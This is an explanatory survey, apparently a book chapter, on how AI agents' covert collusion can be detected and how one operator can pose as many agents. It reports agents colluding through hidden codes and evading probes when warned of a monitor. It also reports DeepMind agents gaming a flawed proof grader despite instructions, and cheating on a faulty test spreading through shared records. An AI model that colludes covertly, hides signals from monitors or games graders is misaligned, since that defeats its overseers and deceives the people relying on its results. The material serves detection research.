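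Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, quantified this comparison by replaying logged prompts, which avoids interfering with a live market. For each message, Denamganaï collected five replies to the original and five to the reworded version, then classified each reply as lowering the price, holding it, raising it or withdrawing the offer. The distance between the two sets is half the sum of the absolute differences in each action's share of replies.

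Suppose the partner lowers its price in all five replies to the original message, but lowers it in only one of the five replies to the reworded message and holds it in the other four. The share of "lower" falls by 0.8 and the share of "hold" rises by 0.8, so the distance is 0.8. If the outsider raises its price in every reply to both messages, its distance is 0, and the gap between partner and outsider is 0.8. Because models vary from one reply to the next, Denamganaï also measured the distance between two sets of replies to the same unchanged message and subtracted it.

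The experiments used a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running the model DeepSeek v4-flash. Each market lasted ten hours, and each seller could send the others one message an hour. In some markets, two sellers had the code from the example above. Denamganaï wrote the first seller's remarks in advance. Each remark had an S version and an L version with the same meaning, and he chose between them at random. As a baseline, Claude Haiku 5.5 read the sellers' messages and judged whether there was collusion in the market.

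| Market | Gap between partner and outsider (95% interval) | Markets flagged by the message reader |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, first seller states its plan openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, and a stated plan that agrees with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
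| Code, and a stated plan that contradicts it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 (the same markets) |

The gap was large whenever the sellers had a code and close to zero otherwise. In the first run, the gap came entirely from the partner, whose distance was 0.615, while the outsider's was 0.000. When the first seller stated its plan openly, the outsider responded slightly, but the gap stayed near zero because the rewording kept the plan intact. The test can therefore distinguish a private signal from a public statement.

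Claude did poorly in comparison. When it read only the first seller's messages, it found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion, because the sellers whose messages weren't scripted talked openly about price floors. Denamganaï counts these as false alarms, since nobody had told the sellers to collude. But a competition authority would probably want to know about competitors who discuss price floors, so Claude may have been partly right.

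The gaps in the table are averages over ten markets and don't show how often the test would catch a single pair of agents, for which an investigator would have only nine usable hours in a ten-hour market. The code was also an easy one, because the partner had explicit instructions, which it followed in 35 of 36 hours of a trial run, and rewording reliably changed the first letter. Because Denamganaï scripted the speaker, the experiment provides no evidence that a model would invent such a code.

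The result fits an earlier finding in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) that a sender and receiver benefit from sharing hidden background knowledge. That paper also showed that rewording a message can't remove information carried by the choice of what to say. If the sales agents had agreed that any remark about shipping means "keep your price", every faithful rewording would still be about shipping, and the gap would be zero.

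The test can also fail because the outsider runs the same model as the partner, so it would understand a convention that comes from the model's training. If two agents used a habit like Claude's repeated passwords as a signal, a fresh copy of the model might react to it just as the partner does.

Two honest agents can also produce a gap. Suppose the food company's purchasing agent adds a message authentication code to each request it sends the auditing agent. Rewording a request makes its code invalid, so the auditing agent rejects it. An outsider without the key can't check the code, so it treats the original and the reworded request the same way. Denamganaï therefore presents the test as a way to detect private channels, not collusion as such.

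Denamganaï warns that colluders could also use authentication to defeat the test. For example, a partner whose key program accepted each tag only once would reject both the replayed original and the reworded copy. It would respond to neither, so the gap would disappear.

### Agents of different operators

The food company can't run this test on its suppliers' agents, because a rival carton maker is unlikely to hand over its agent's prompts. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) considers what a monitor could do if it had access to some of the agents' messages, tool calls and timing, but to nothing inside agents that other companies run.

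The proposed detector combines five signals. The main one is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If the wording of one maker's cover letter always predicted which of two equally likely makers would win the tender, the wording would carry one bit of information about the winner. Between honest bidders, the figure should be close to zero. Another signal is whether agents and outcomes are more closely linked in the true records than in many copies with the agents' names shuffled. The other three are unusual vocabulary, the timing of messages and patterns in tool calls.

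The monitor would set its alarm threshold so that only 1% or 0.1% of honest episodes triggered an alarm. Ghanem wants to test it in procurement auctions, peer review and code review against an opponent that knows the monitor's design and keeps changing its code to avoid detection. The August 2026 paper labels all its result figures as illustrative placeholders, so the monitor has no measured detection or false-alarm rate yet.

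The paper does contain a mathematical limit that applies to any detector of this kind:

detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2)

Here α is the false-alarm rate, and ε measures how far the colluders' visible behaviour differs from innocent behaviour. If the two are identical, ε is zero and the detector flags colluders no more often than it flags honest agents. In Ghanem's example, ε is 0.005, so √(ε/2) is 0.05. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 6% of colluding groups. If it has access to only a quarter of the colluders' messages, the limit falls to 3.5%.

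The monitor may do better by observing more messages. If ε is 0.005 for each message and the messages are independent, the differences add up to 0.5 after 100 messages, and the limit rises to 51%, though a real detector could do much worse. More messages don't help when ε is exactly zero, which a shared key can achieve by making hidden messages statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

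Ghanem therefore expects detection to work only when colluders exchange more than a certain amount of hidden information per round. They may need very little, since two bits are enough to name one of four carton makers as the next winner. This limit applies to a monitor that only watches. Ghanem suggests that a monitor might do better if it interferes with the messages, and Denamganaï's rewording test uses the same principle.

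### Measuring the damage

Another approach is to measure the harm done by the agents' cooperation, regardless of how they communicate. In *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the agents share a task with a known scoring rule, such as dividing up software repairs or transferring patients between hospitals. They discuss the task for several rounds and then choose their actions.

The measure is regret, the difference between the score the agents could have reached by cooperating and the score they did reach. Suppose four agents can earn 20 points by dividing a list of repairs sensibly, but two of them privately agree to take easy repairs and avoid the urgent ones. If the other two agents' choices stay the same, the total falls to 16, so the regret is 4. The pair counts as colluding if the regret reaches a threshold the auditor chooses. Agents often can't reach the best possible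 score in practice, so the auditor can instead compare their score with what the same agents earn when none of them collude.

Agents may also pursue a private goal only in part. The framework describes an agent's aim as (1 − λ) × the shared score + λ × the private score, where λ runs from 0 for a fully cooperative agent to 1 for one that ignores the shared task. Suppose one action is worth 6 points to the group and none to the colluding pair, while another is worth 2 points to the group and 8 to the pair. The first action scores higher at λ = 0.25 (4.5 to 3.5), but the second scores higher at λ = 0.5 (5 to 3). λ is the auditor's description of how strongly the private goal appears to influence the agent, which doesn't calculate these scores itself.

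Nakamura and colleagues also had a language model judge the agents' conversations, and the two measures often gave different results. Agents that planned collusion in their messages often chose harmless actions afterwards, which the team calls "collusion on paper". The agents may have coordinated badly, had no harmful action available, or been stopped by safeguards. An auditor who read only the conversations would overestimate the damage in these cases, and would miss agents that did harm without discussing it.

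The experiment most relevant to spontaneous collusion gave two agents a secret channel without telling them to collude. Most of the nineteen models tested showed some tendency to collude. But the paper's example of a message from such a channel sounds helpful. One agent claims the task of copying posters because it suits its skills, suggests tasks for its partner, and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" In the matching example where the agents were told to collude, they plan to play a prank on the teacher and leave the heavy work to others.

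The secret-channel experiment shows what agents do when they can talk privately, but a lower group score alone doesn't establish that they meant to work against the group. A private agreement can lower the score simply because the other agents don't know about it.

An auditor who uses regret to detect collusion also needs the right score. If the score for the two sales agents were the carton makers' combined profit, an agreement on high prices would raise it, and the auditor would find no regret. To detect the collusion, the score would have to include the food company's losses. Honest mistakes lower a score too, so an auditor needs several runs to distinguish a colluding pair from an incompetent one.

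### Looking inside the models

An operator that runs the models itself can examine their activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect something from these numbers, such as whether the model is lying.

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested probes for collusion on their benchmark, NARCBench. The training scenarios cover 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law. In each scenario, a committee of four agents chooses between two options. In the colluding runs, some of the agents first meet in a private channel and agree to push the committee towards the worse option. The probe is trained to distinguish the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones, and then gives each agent a suspicion score.

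The monitor has to combine these scores into one verdict on the group. It could take the highest score, or subtract the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1, the highest is 2.1 and the difference is 1.95 − 0.05 = 1.9. If an alarming topic raises all four agents' scores to 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, the highest is still 2.1, but the difference is only 0.2. Using the difference avoids a false alarm in this case, but it assumes that exactly two of the four agents collude. Rose and colleagues argue that probably no single rule works best for every group size and signal strength, and they found none that did in their experiments.

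The team tested whether the probes worked on unfamiliar tasks by applying them, without retraining, to settings such as code review, stock manipulation and blackjack. In the blackjack games, one player secretly tells another about the remaining cards through ordinary table talk. The team measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best rule reached 0.99 to 1.00 in blackjack on each of four open-weight models. Claude Sonnet, which read the transcripts and had seen examples from the training scenarios, caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

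These blackjack scores probably overstate how well the rules would work in real use, because an operator would have to choose a rule before knowing which one worked best. There were also only 20 honest blackjack runs, so even if none had triggered an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%.

### Detecting the instruction instead of the collusion

Another weakness of NARCBench's training scenarios is that every colluding agent was told to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could do well just by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused it. Their main experiment used 2,500 committee discussions based on NARCBench's scenarios, with the model Qwen3-14B playing all the agents.

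A probe trained in the same way as NARCBench's distinguished colluders from refusers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46. The team also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Their version flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples. At a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of the honest discussions, it caught 86% of the attempts before the committee voted. The better of two language models that read the transcripts caught 25%. But the refusers' prompts also contained a note that they had declined, so the probe could have learned to look for an instruction without such a note. When the team removed the instruction and the private messages from the text and scored the same public messages again, the probe's AUROC for colluders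 against refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

The timing of a test can also inflate its results. A rule that looks for votes for the colluders' preferred option has an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it detects nothing beforehand, when an operator could still intervene. NARCBench scores its main committee runs after the vote. The transcript readers were at a disadvantage because in 57% of the attempts no colluder argued publicly for the preferred option before the vote, which left little evidence in the transcripts.

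A probe that recognises instructions can still be useful. Suppose the supplier's agent reads an email with a hidden instruction to join a price agreement. The supplier may not know about the email, so an alarm could help it discover the attack. But the alarm would probably sound even if the agent had ignored the instruction, so it wouldn't show that the agent had done anything wrong.

To train a probe on agents' decisions, the researchers gave all the agents the same instruction to collude and told them they could choose whether to follow it. By the team's looser standard, 1,802 agents colluded and 560 refused. Because both groups had received the instruction, the probe couldn't tell them apart by whether the instruction was present. It distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, even after the team removed the instruction from the text.

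This probe was weaker as an alarm. Its best version caught 45% of the attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and more training examples didn't help. Most of its worst false alarms came from agents that had honestly coordinated in private. If collusion is as rare as in the previous section's example, false alarms could outnumber real ones even at that 1% rate.

Agents can also try to avoid detection. When the researchers told all the agents that a monitor was examining their messages and activations, the share of attempts caught by the stronger probe, trained with refusers, fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade the monitor, the share fell further, to 55%. Resetting the probe's threshold recovered much of the loss. These agents were only prompted to hide, and agents trained to beat the probe might do better.

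### How the detectors compare

The published figures can't simply be ranked, because a gap between a partner and an outsider, an AUROC and a loss of points measure different things. An operator may also lack the access that the most accurate detector needs.

| Detector | What the monitor needs | Detection | False alarms | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner-outsider test, Denamganaï | Logged prompts and a copy of the partner's model | Average gap of 0.48 to 0.59 with a code | Average gap near zero without a code; no rate for single pairs | Codes carried by meaning, and collusion without messages |
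| Message, tool and timing analysis, Ghanem | Visible behaviour only | No measurements | Target of 1% or 0.1%, not yet measured | Small amounts of well-hidden information |
| Regret, Nakamura and colleagues | A score for the shared task | Some collusion in most of 19 models with a secret channel | Honest mistakes also cause regret | Harm that the score leaves out |
| NARCBench probes, Rose and colleagues | Activations of every agent | AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in blackjack with the best rule | Only 20 honest blackjack runs to measure them | Agents that refuse an instruction look like colluders |
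| Probe trained on agents' choices, Mohsin and Rahman | Activations of every agent | 45% of attempts | 1% | Honest private coordination looks like collusion |

Each detector provides only part of the proof that the competition authority needed in the previous section. The partner-outsider test gives evidence of a private signal and shows which agent acts on it, while regret measures harm. An operator with both could first look for pairs that respond to a private signal, then check whether their actions damage the shared task. This would probably clear many honest agents that authenticate their messages, but it would still miss agents that collude without communicating.

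### From instructed to spontaneous collusion

Researchers instruct agents to collude so that they know which runs should trigger an alarm. This fairly tests whether a detector can find a particular kind of collusion, but it doesn't measure how often agents would collude on their own, and spontaneous collusion may look different. Denamganaï describes the instructed letter code as the easiest case for the partner-outsider test.

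Two tests of the probes on spontaneous collusion had disappointing results. Rose and colleagues applied their probes to environments built by other researchers, where agents colluded without being instructed to, and found that the probes transferred only partly. In one of these environments, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so a monitor that searched the transcripts for explicit agreements would have found almost none.

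Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on another set of spontaneous collusion episodes without retraining it and got an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. A simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 because these agents discussed their collusion openly. Agents that collude spontaneously can evidently say almost nothing about it or discuss it explicitly, and a detector that works for one kind of collusion may be useless for the other.

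In a further experiment, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into the model's weights instead of stating it in the prompt. Their stronger probe ranked agents with the hidden goal above honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the alarm threshold from the earlier experiments, it flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups as well as all the colluding ones. The probe trained on choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. An operator would have to reset the threshold for each new setting, using runs already known to be honest. Even this test used goals chosen by the researchers, which the model had learned from the replies of instructed colluders.

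The secret-channel experiment in *Colosseum* is closer to spontaneous behaviour, although the researchers supplied the channel. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied needed no such channel, so a detector for hidden messages would probably miss them. Denamganaï's test likewise showed no gap when two sellers shared a bonus but had no code.

The agents on OpenAI's improvised board wrote their assignments and plans in plain words, so a monitor wouldn't have needed to decode them. But according to Rose and colleagues, nobody was monitoring the channels they used. In a case like this, finding the channel matters more than improving tests for hidden meaning.

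## Many keys, one operator

The food company is considering a new carton maker, and its purchasing agent asks earlier customers for references. Ten agents reply that the boxes were sturdy and arrived on time. Each has its own key, answers a fresh nonce correctly and presents a valid credential. But a marketing firm that works for the carton maker runs all ten. The checks worked as designed, since every agent held its key.

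This is a Sybil attack, in which one party presents itself as many to gain the influence of many. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* lists it under spoofing, although each identity in the swarm is valid on its own. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an attacker can use such identities to fake a consensus, manipulate ratings or distort any other process that relies on the number of agents. The attacker may not even need to create extra identities. The same report describes a study by Cui and Du in which an attacker controlled a minority of the agents in a debate and used confident arguments to persuade the others of a chosen conclusion.

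### Douceur's argument

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that a computer cannot reliably tell whether strangers on a network are different parties unless a trusted authority vouches for them. The paper distinguishes an entity, the actual party, from an identity, the name or key that party presents. A verifier can learn about a stranger from a trusted authority, from its own tests or from parties it has already accepted. Douceur examines what a verifier can establish from the last two sources alone.

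Two strangers can prove directly that they are two only by doing something that one could not do alone. For example, the purchasing agent could send each of the ten agents a different random number and ask for a text that contains that number and has a hash ending in 20 zero bits. The only known way to find such a text is to try many, and each extra zero bit doubles the expected work. If one computer has time to solve only one puzzle, ten correct answers suggest ten computers.

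Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

1. A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities. If the purchasing agent allows a minute because an honest customer's old laptop needs that long, a firm with a machine 50 times as fast can pose as 50 customers.
2. If the verifier tests the identities one after another, a single machine can present any number of them, because it is free again after each puzzle.
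3. If the verifier accepts anyone for whom three accepted parties vouch, an operator that gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes.
4. If honest verifiers run their tests at different times, even a weak machine can multiply. With 12 verifiers and three vouchers required, it can present one identity to the first three verifiers, another to the next three, and so on. It ends up with four identities, each with enough vouchers.

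Preventing the attack without an authority would therefore require all parties to have nearly equal resources and to test all identities at the same time. Each newcomer would also need more vouchers than there are dishonest parties in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network. His other assumptions, that every message arrives and nobody can break the cryptography, make defense easier, so a real network is unlikely to do better.

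The argument applies well to AI agents. The marketing firm can rent more computing power for an hour, and one language model can write ten different references as easily as one. Asking for long answers under time pressure would only show how much model access the firm has paid for.

The argument applies to strangers. If the food company's buyers have visited two customers' warehouses, they know that there are two customers. The authority can also be an organisation that nobody thinks of as one. Douceur describes a storage system that identified computers by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. He warns that such a system can become insecure when somebody changes the address rules for unrelated reasons.

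His first limit also suggests a defence. If each identity costs something, an attacker with a fixed budget can afford only so many. The defence depends on the price, which is very low in existing agent markets.

### Reviews for less than a cent

*AgentValve* (2026) reports that more than 550,000 agent identities had been registered in blockchain-based markets by October 2026. Many of these markets use ERC-8004, a standard that lets anyone register an agent and lets other accounts rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in January until 13 May.

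They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description with at least one service address. On Ethereum, the top 1% of account holders owned 58.5% of the agents. The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a new account, sending it a little money and rating the agent from there.

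To look for reviewers controlled by the same operator, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers whose money came from a common source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without a valid rating after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
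| Median cost of submitting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

A few ratings are often enough. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and the highest possible rating is 100, the number of top ratings needed to raise the average to τ is

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ), rounded up.

An agent with ten ratings and an average of 80 needs ten more ratings of 100 to reach 90. On Base, these would cost less than 3 cents. The median agent has so few ratings that it needs only one more. The standard doesn't limit ratings to 100, so a single rating of 190 would also raise the first agent's average to 90.

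Some of the flagged activity may have been promotion or automated testing rather than fraud, and little money was at stake in these markets. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments. But the attack would cost the same if an agent were bidding for a 4,100-euro order.

Moltbook, the social network for agents, had the same problem without a blockchain. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* found only 17,000 human owners behind the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. Moltbook set no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, so a simple program could have created millions.

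### Five opinions or one

Suppose now that the food company really does run honest checks. Five agents examine each invoice, and the majority decides whether to pay. Each agent is wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or five of them err:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

If a company runs five agents that each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong 0.86% of the time, less than a tenth of the error rate of one agent. If the five are copies that always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the company has paid for five agents to get the reliability of one. Giving each copy its own key doesn't make their errors independent.

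Most real groups probably lie between these extremes. Suppose 5% of invoices contain a trick that fools all five agents, and each agent also makes independent errors on the rest, for a total error rate of 10% per agent. The majority is then wrong about 5.1% of the time. Adding more agents with the same weakness could not bring that figure below 5%.

Choosing models from different companies does less to avoid shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared a larger proportion of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had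 made them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, using the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

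The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Some of these questions are ambiguous even to people, so several judges could be "wrong" for a good reason. Kohli adjusted for how much the 100 people had disagreed and found that this ambiguity explained only a small part of the panel's poor result. The panel included older models such as GPT-4o, but similar results appear elsewhere. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote could not identify which one.

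Models' confidence doesn't expose the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to be confident about the wrong answers they shared. The study used only 46 questions, and some of its comparisons were not statistically significant. It also notes that a faulty question can make several good models appear to share an error.

An operator can look for models that fail differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their replies to open-ended questions. Two replies that compress much better together than separately share patterns of wording. The study corrected for how often each character appeared, then compared the models' errors on ten separate tests. The pairs of models with the least similar patterns shared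 about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. The food company could use this method to choose its five checking agents, though the relationship was modest and the study didn't test agents with tools and memories.

An outsider has a harder task because the purchasing agent usually doesn't know which models wrote the ten references, and the marketing firm could deliberately use ten different ones. Different models run by one operator can still follow the same instruction to praise the cartons.

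### How cheating spread among a hundred agents

Agents can also lose their independence by reading one another's work. In 2026, Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents to prove. The agents all ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their instructions forbade cheating. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that the agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a library of every proof an automatic grader had accepted.

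The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader that made it accept worthless proofs. Once accepted, those proofs went into the library, where other agents found and copied the trick. In the next 27 minutes, the grader accepted the group's proofs for the remaining 34 problems.

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups. Nine per cent used the flaw without apparent hesitation, and 5% refused at first but later joined in. Another 24% refused and protested, for example by warning others or filing bug reports. The remaining 62% never noticed what was happening. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

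The agents who changed their minds were influenced by the group. They saw cheats go unpunished, and one concluded that the warning in its instructions was a bluff. Each problem closed as soon as somebody submitted an accepted proof, so an honest agent could spend an hour on a proof and lose the credit to a cheat. The protesters couldn't remove false proofs from the library, and nobody read their complaints during the run.

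In the experiment, some copies of the same model under the same rule cheated, some protested and some noticed nothing, so copies do not always err together. The false proofs still got through because the grader was the only check that counted. A hundred separate keys would have shown who submitted each proof, but the grader would still have accepted the 34 false ones.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what makes such cheating spread. The agents had to write programs, but one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. They could report the fault or break the rules by writing code just to pass the test. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that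 saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats didn't fully stop agents from copying them. When an AI reviewer had read the code and rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one still cheated, perhaps because they could still see how to cheat from the record. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once a cheat had been marked as accepted in the record, most agents cheated even after a warning.

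The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the safe behavior doesn't extend to every Claude model. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments started with a cheat that the researcher had planted.

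These results give the food company a reason to keep its five checking agents from seeing one another's verdicts before they vote. Each agent could first send a hash of its verdict combined with a random number, then reveal both after all five hashes had arrived. The hash would keep the verdict secret and prevent the agent from changing it. This would keep honest agents from influencing one another, but it wouldn't stop the marketing firm from deciding all ten references in advance.

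### Fees and deposits

The simplest defence against one operator creating many identities is to charge for each one. Suppose the carton maker expects a profit of 1,000 euros from the food company's order and needs ten references to win it. A registration fee has to exceed 100 euros to make the attack unprofitable. A real customer would have to pay the same fee to write a single reference, and most would probably not bother. The fee could drive away honest reviewers while the marketing firm stayed.

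The firm can also reuse its ten identities. If it sells references to 50 carton makers, the 1,000 euros it paid in fees comes to 20 euros per client. A fee for every reference would prevent this saving, but honest customers would also have to pay it each time they wrote one. The firm can pay either fee without renting an identity or setting up a shell company.

A deposit is fairer to honest users because they get it back. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses deposits as a way to discipline an agent that can abandon its name. In their model, a good reputation attracts business, which gives the agent a reason to be honest but also increases the amount it could gain by cheating. Cheating pays if the immediate gain exceeds the future business lost plus the cost of starting again.

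For example, a carton maker's agent could take the food company's 4,100 euros and deliver nothing. If cheating would cost it 3,000 euros in future profit and 100 euros to rebuild under a new name, it would still come out 1,000 euros ahead. A deposit of more than 1,000 euros makes cheating unprofitable, provided somebody can prove the fraud and seize the money. At 6% interest, a 1,000-euro deposit costs an honest seller 60 euros a year. Gatta and colleagues note that a larger deposit makes honest operation more expensive and can also affect how much effort the agent puts in.

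An operator can lose a deposit for proven misconduct, but requiring one doesn't stop a single operator from posing as many. The marketing firm could put down 1,000 euros for each of its ten agents, get the money back a month later and lose only about 50 euros in interest. For the firm to lose more, the food company would have to prove that the references were false, which is difficult when the writers all confirm one another's stories.

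A market could instead weight each vote by the size of the deposit. Splitting 10,000 euros among ten identities would then give the firm no more weight than depositing it all under one name. But the richest operator would have the most influence, and a small bakery's honest opinion of the cartons would count for almost nothing.

### Counting people and companies

If identities are too easy to create, a market can count people instead. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one, ideally without revealing who the person is. Each person could then back only one reference, however many agents they ran.

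Somebody has to make sure that nobody enrols twice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but adds that Douceur gave no method for ensuring one identity per party. In practice this requires a slow, costly manual or in-person process, and the certifying authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Honest people would have to travel to an office or have their face or iris scanned, and those without documents might not be able to enrol at all.

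The marketing firm can get around the system by paying ten students 20 euros each to lend their credentials for an afternoon. For 200 euros, it then has ten real, distinct people behind its references. Requiring lenders to confirm each use personally would make this less convenient, but they could still confirm whatever the firm asked. A company with 500 employees may not have to pay, because it can ask its staff to lend their credentials.

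Personhood is also an awkward unit to count by for business agents, because the food company's purchasing agent acts for the company rather than for one employee. Credentials that name the operator would work better, since the buyer could count companies instead of keys. The ten references would then count as one, provided the marketing firm used its own name.

With operator identifiers, a market could also cap references, for example at one per company. This would be unfair to a supermarket chain whose 200 branches had each bought cartons and had different experiences. A higher cap would be fairer to the chain but would also allow the marketing firm more references. Requiring a company number would exclude a market trader who isn't registered, and the loss of privacy discussed earlier would affect everyone.

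Shell companies defeat both measures. Suppose it costs 100 euros a year to register and maintain a company with no staff. For 1,000 euros a year, the firm can get ten operator identifiers, each with a genuine entry in a state register. That is much more than ten keys cost, but one order could repay it. Even a fully accurate register would guarantee only that there are ten companies, not that they have ten different owners.

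The food company could therefore ask for proof of separate ownership, such as an entry in a register of owners or an auditor's statement. Honest companies would then have to disclose their shareholders, and perhaps pay for an audit, for a task as small as reporting whether some cartons were sturdy. The firm could still register each shell in the name of a relative or a paid stand-in. An auditor can confirm who owns the shares on paper, but would find it much harder to confirm that no private agreement gives somebody else control.

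A firm that doesn't want to wait for its shells to build up a history could also buy agents that already have one. In ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer to another account. A customer who checked only the length of the record would trust the new owner because of the old owner's conduct.

### Looking for a common owner

Another approach lets anyone register and then searches for identities that seem to belong together. Xiong and colleagues did this using the first payment into each account. They also found reviewers who moved from agent to agent giving the same scores and labels, which is more typical of a program than of independent customers.

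Such a search harms honest users only when it links them by mistake. Two strangers who buy their first digital money from the same exchange can appear to share a funder, unless the investigator recognises the exchange's account. Network addresses are no more reliable, because many companies share a cloud provider. Grouping agents by behaviour is especially risky because two honest companies that use the same model may produce very similar reviews. A small business that lost a reference this way might never find out why.

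A determined operator can also hide the links by funding each account through a different exchange, renting machines from several providers, and having different models write the references at irregular times. Its rented students or shell companies would bring their own bank accounts and addresses. The 59% to 91% of reviewers that Xiong and colleagues flagged had probably made little effort to hide, because they had no reason to. If a market started to act on the method's results, it would catch fewer reviewers.

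A rating can be harder to manipulate if it depends on where trust starts. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates ratings from payments between buyers and sellers, beginning with the parties that a particular buyer already trusts. One of its methods, maximum flow, uses the payments between parties to limit how much trust can pass between them. Suppose the marketing firm's ten agents have paid the carton maker a million euros, but buyers in the food company's trusted network have spent a total of only 20 euros with the agents and the carton maker. No more than 20 euros' worth of trust can flow into that group, however much its members pay one another.

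Ramji and colleagues tested their methods with simulated attackers on 157 days of payment records, which included 66 million transactions worth $6.1 million. Manipulating the ratings of 813 buyers cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose. Real attackers may find strategies that the simulation didn't include. The team works for Circle, which has a business interest in such payments.

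The drawback is that honest newcomers also start with nothing. A good carton maker with no link to the food company's partners would look much like a fraud. A shell company could defeat the rating by selling real goods below cost to trusted buyers until it had enough genuine payments, or by buying a seller that already had them. Both methods are expensive, and making a false crowd more expensive is probably the most that any of these defences can do. The food company should therefore rely on them only when the gain from deceiving it is smaller than what the false crowd costs.

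### Accountability instead of counting

For many purposes, the food company doesn't need to know how many parties it is dealing with. If a carton maker takes its money and delivers nothing, the food company needs a company that must refund it, whether one agent or forty answered the emails. Similarly, the 3,700 names on the German wiki became much less puzzling once OpenAI accepted responsibility for the agents behind them.

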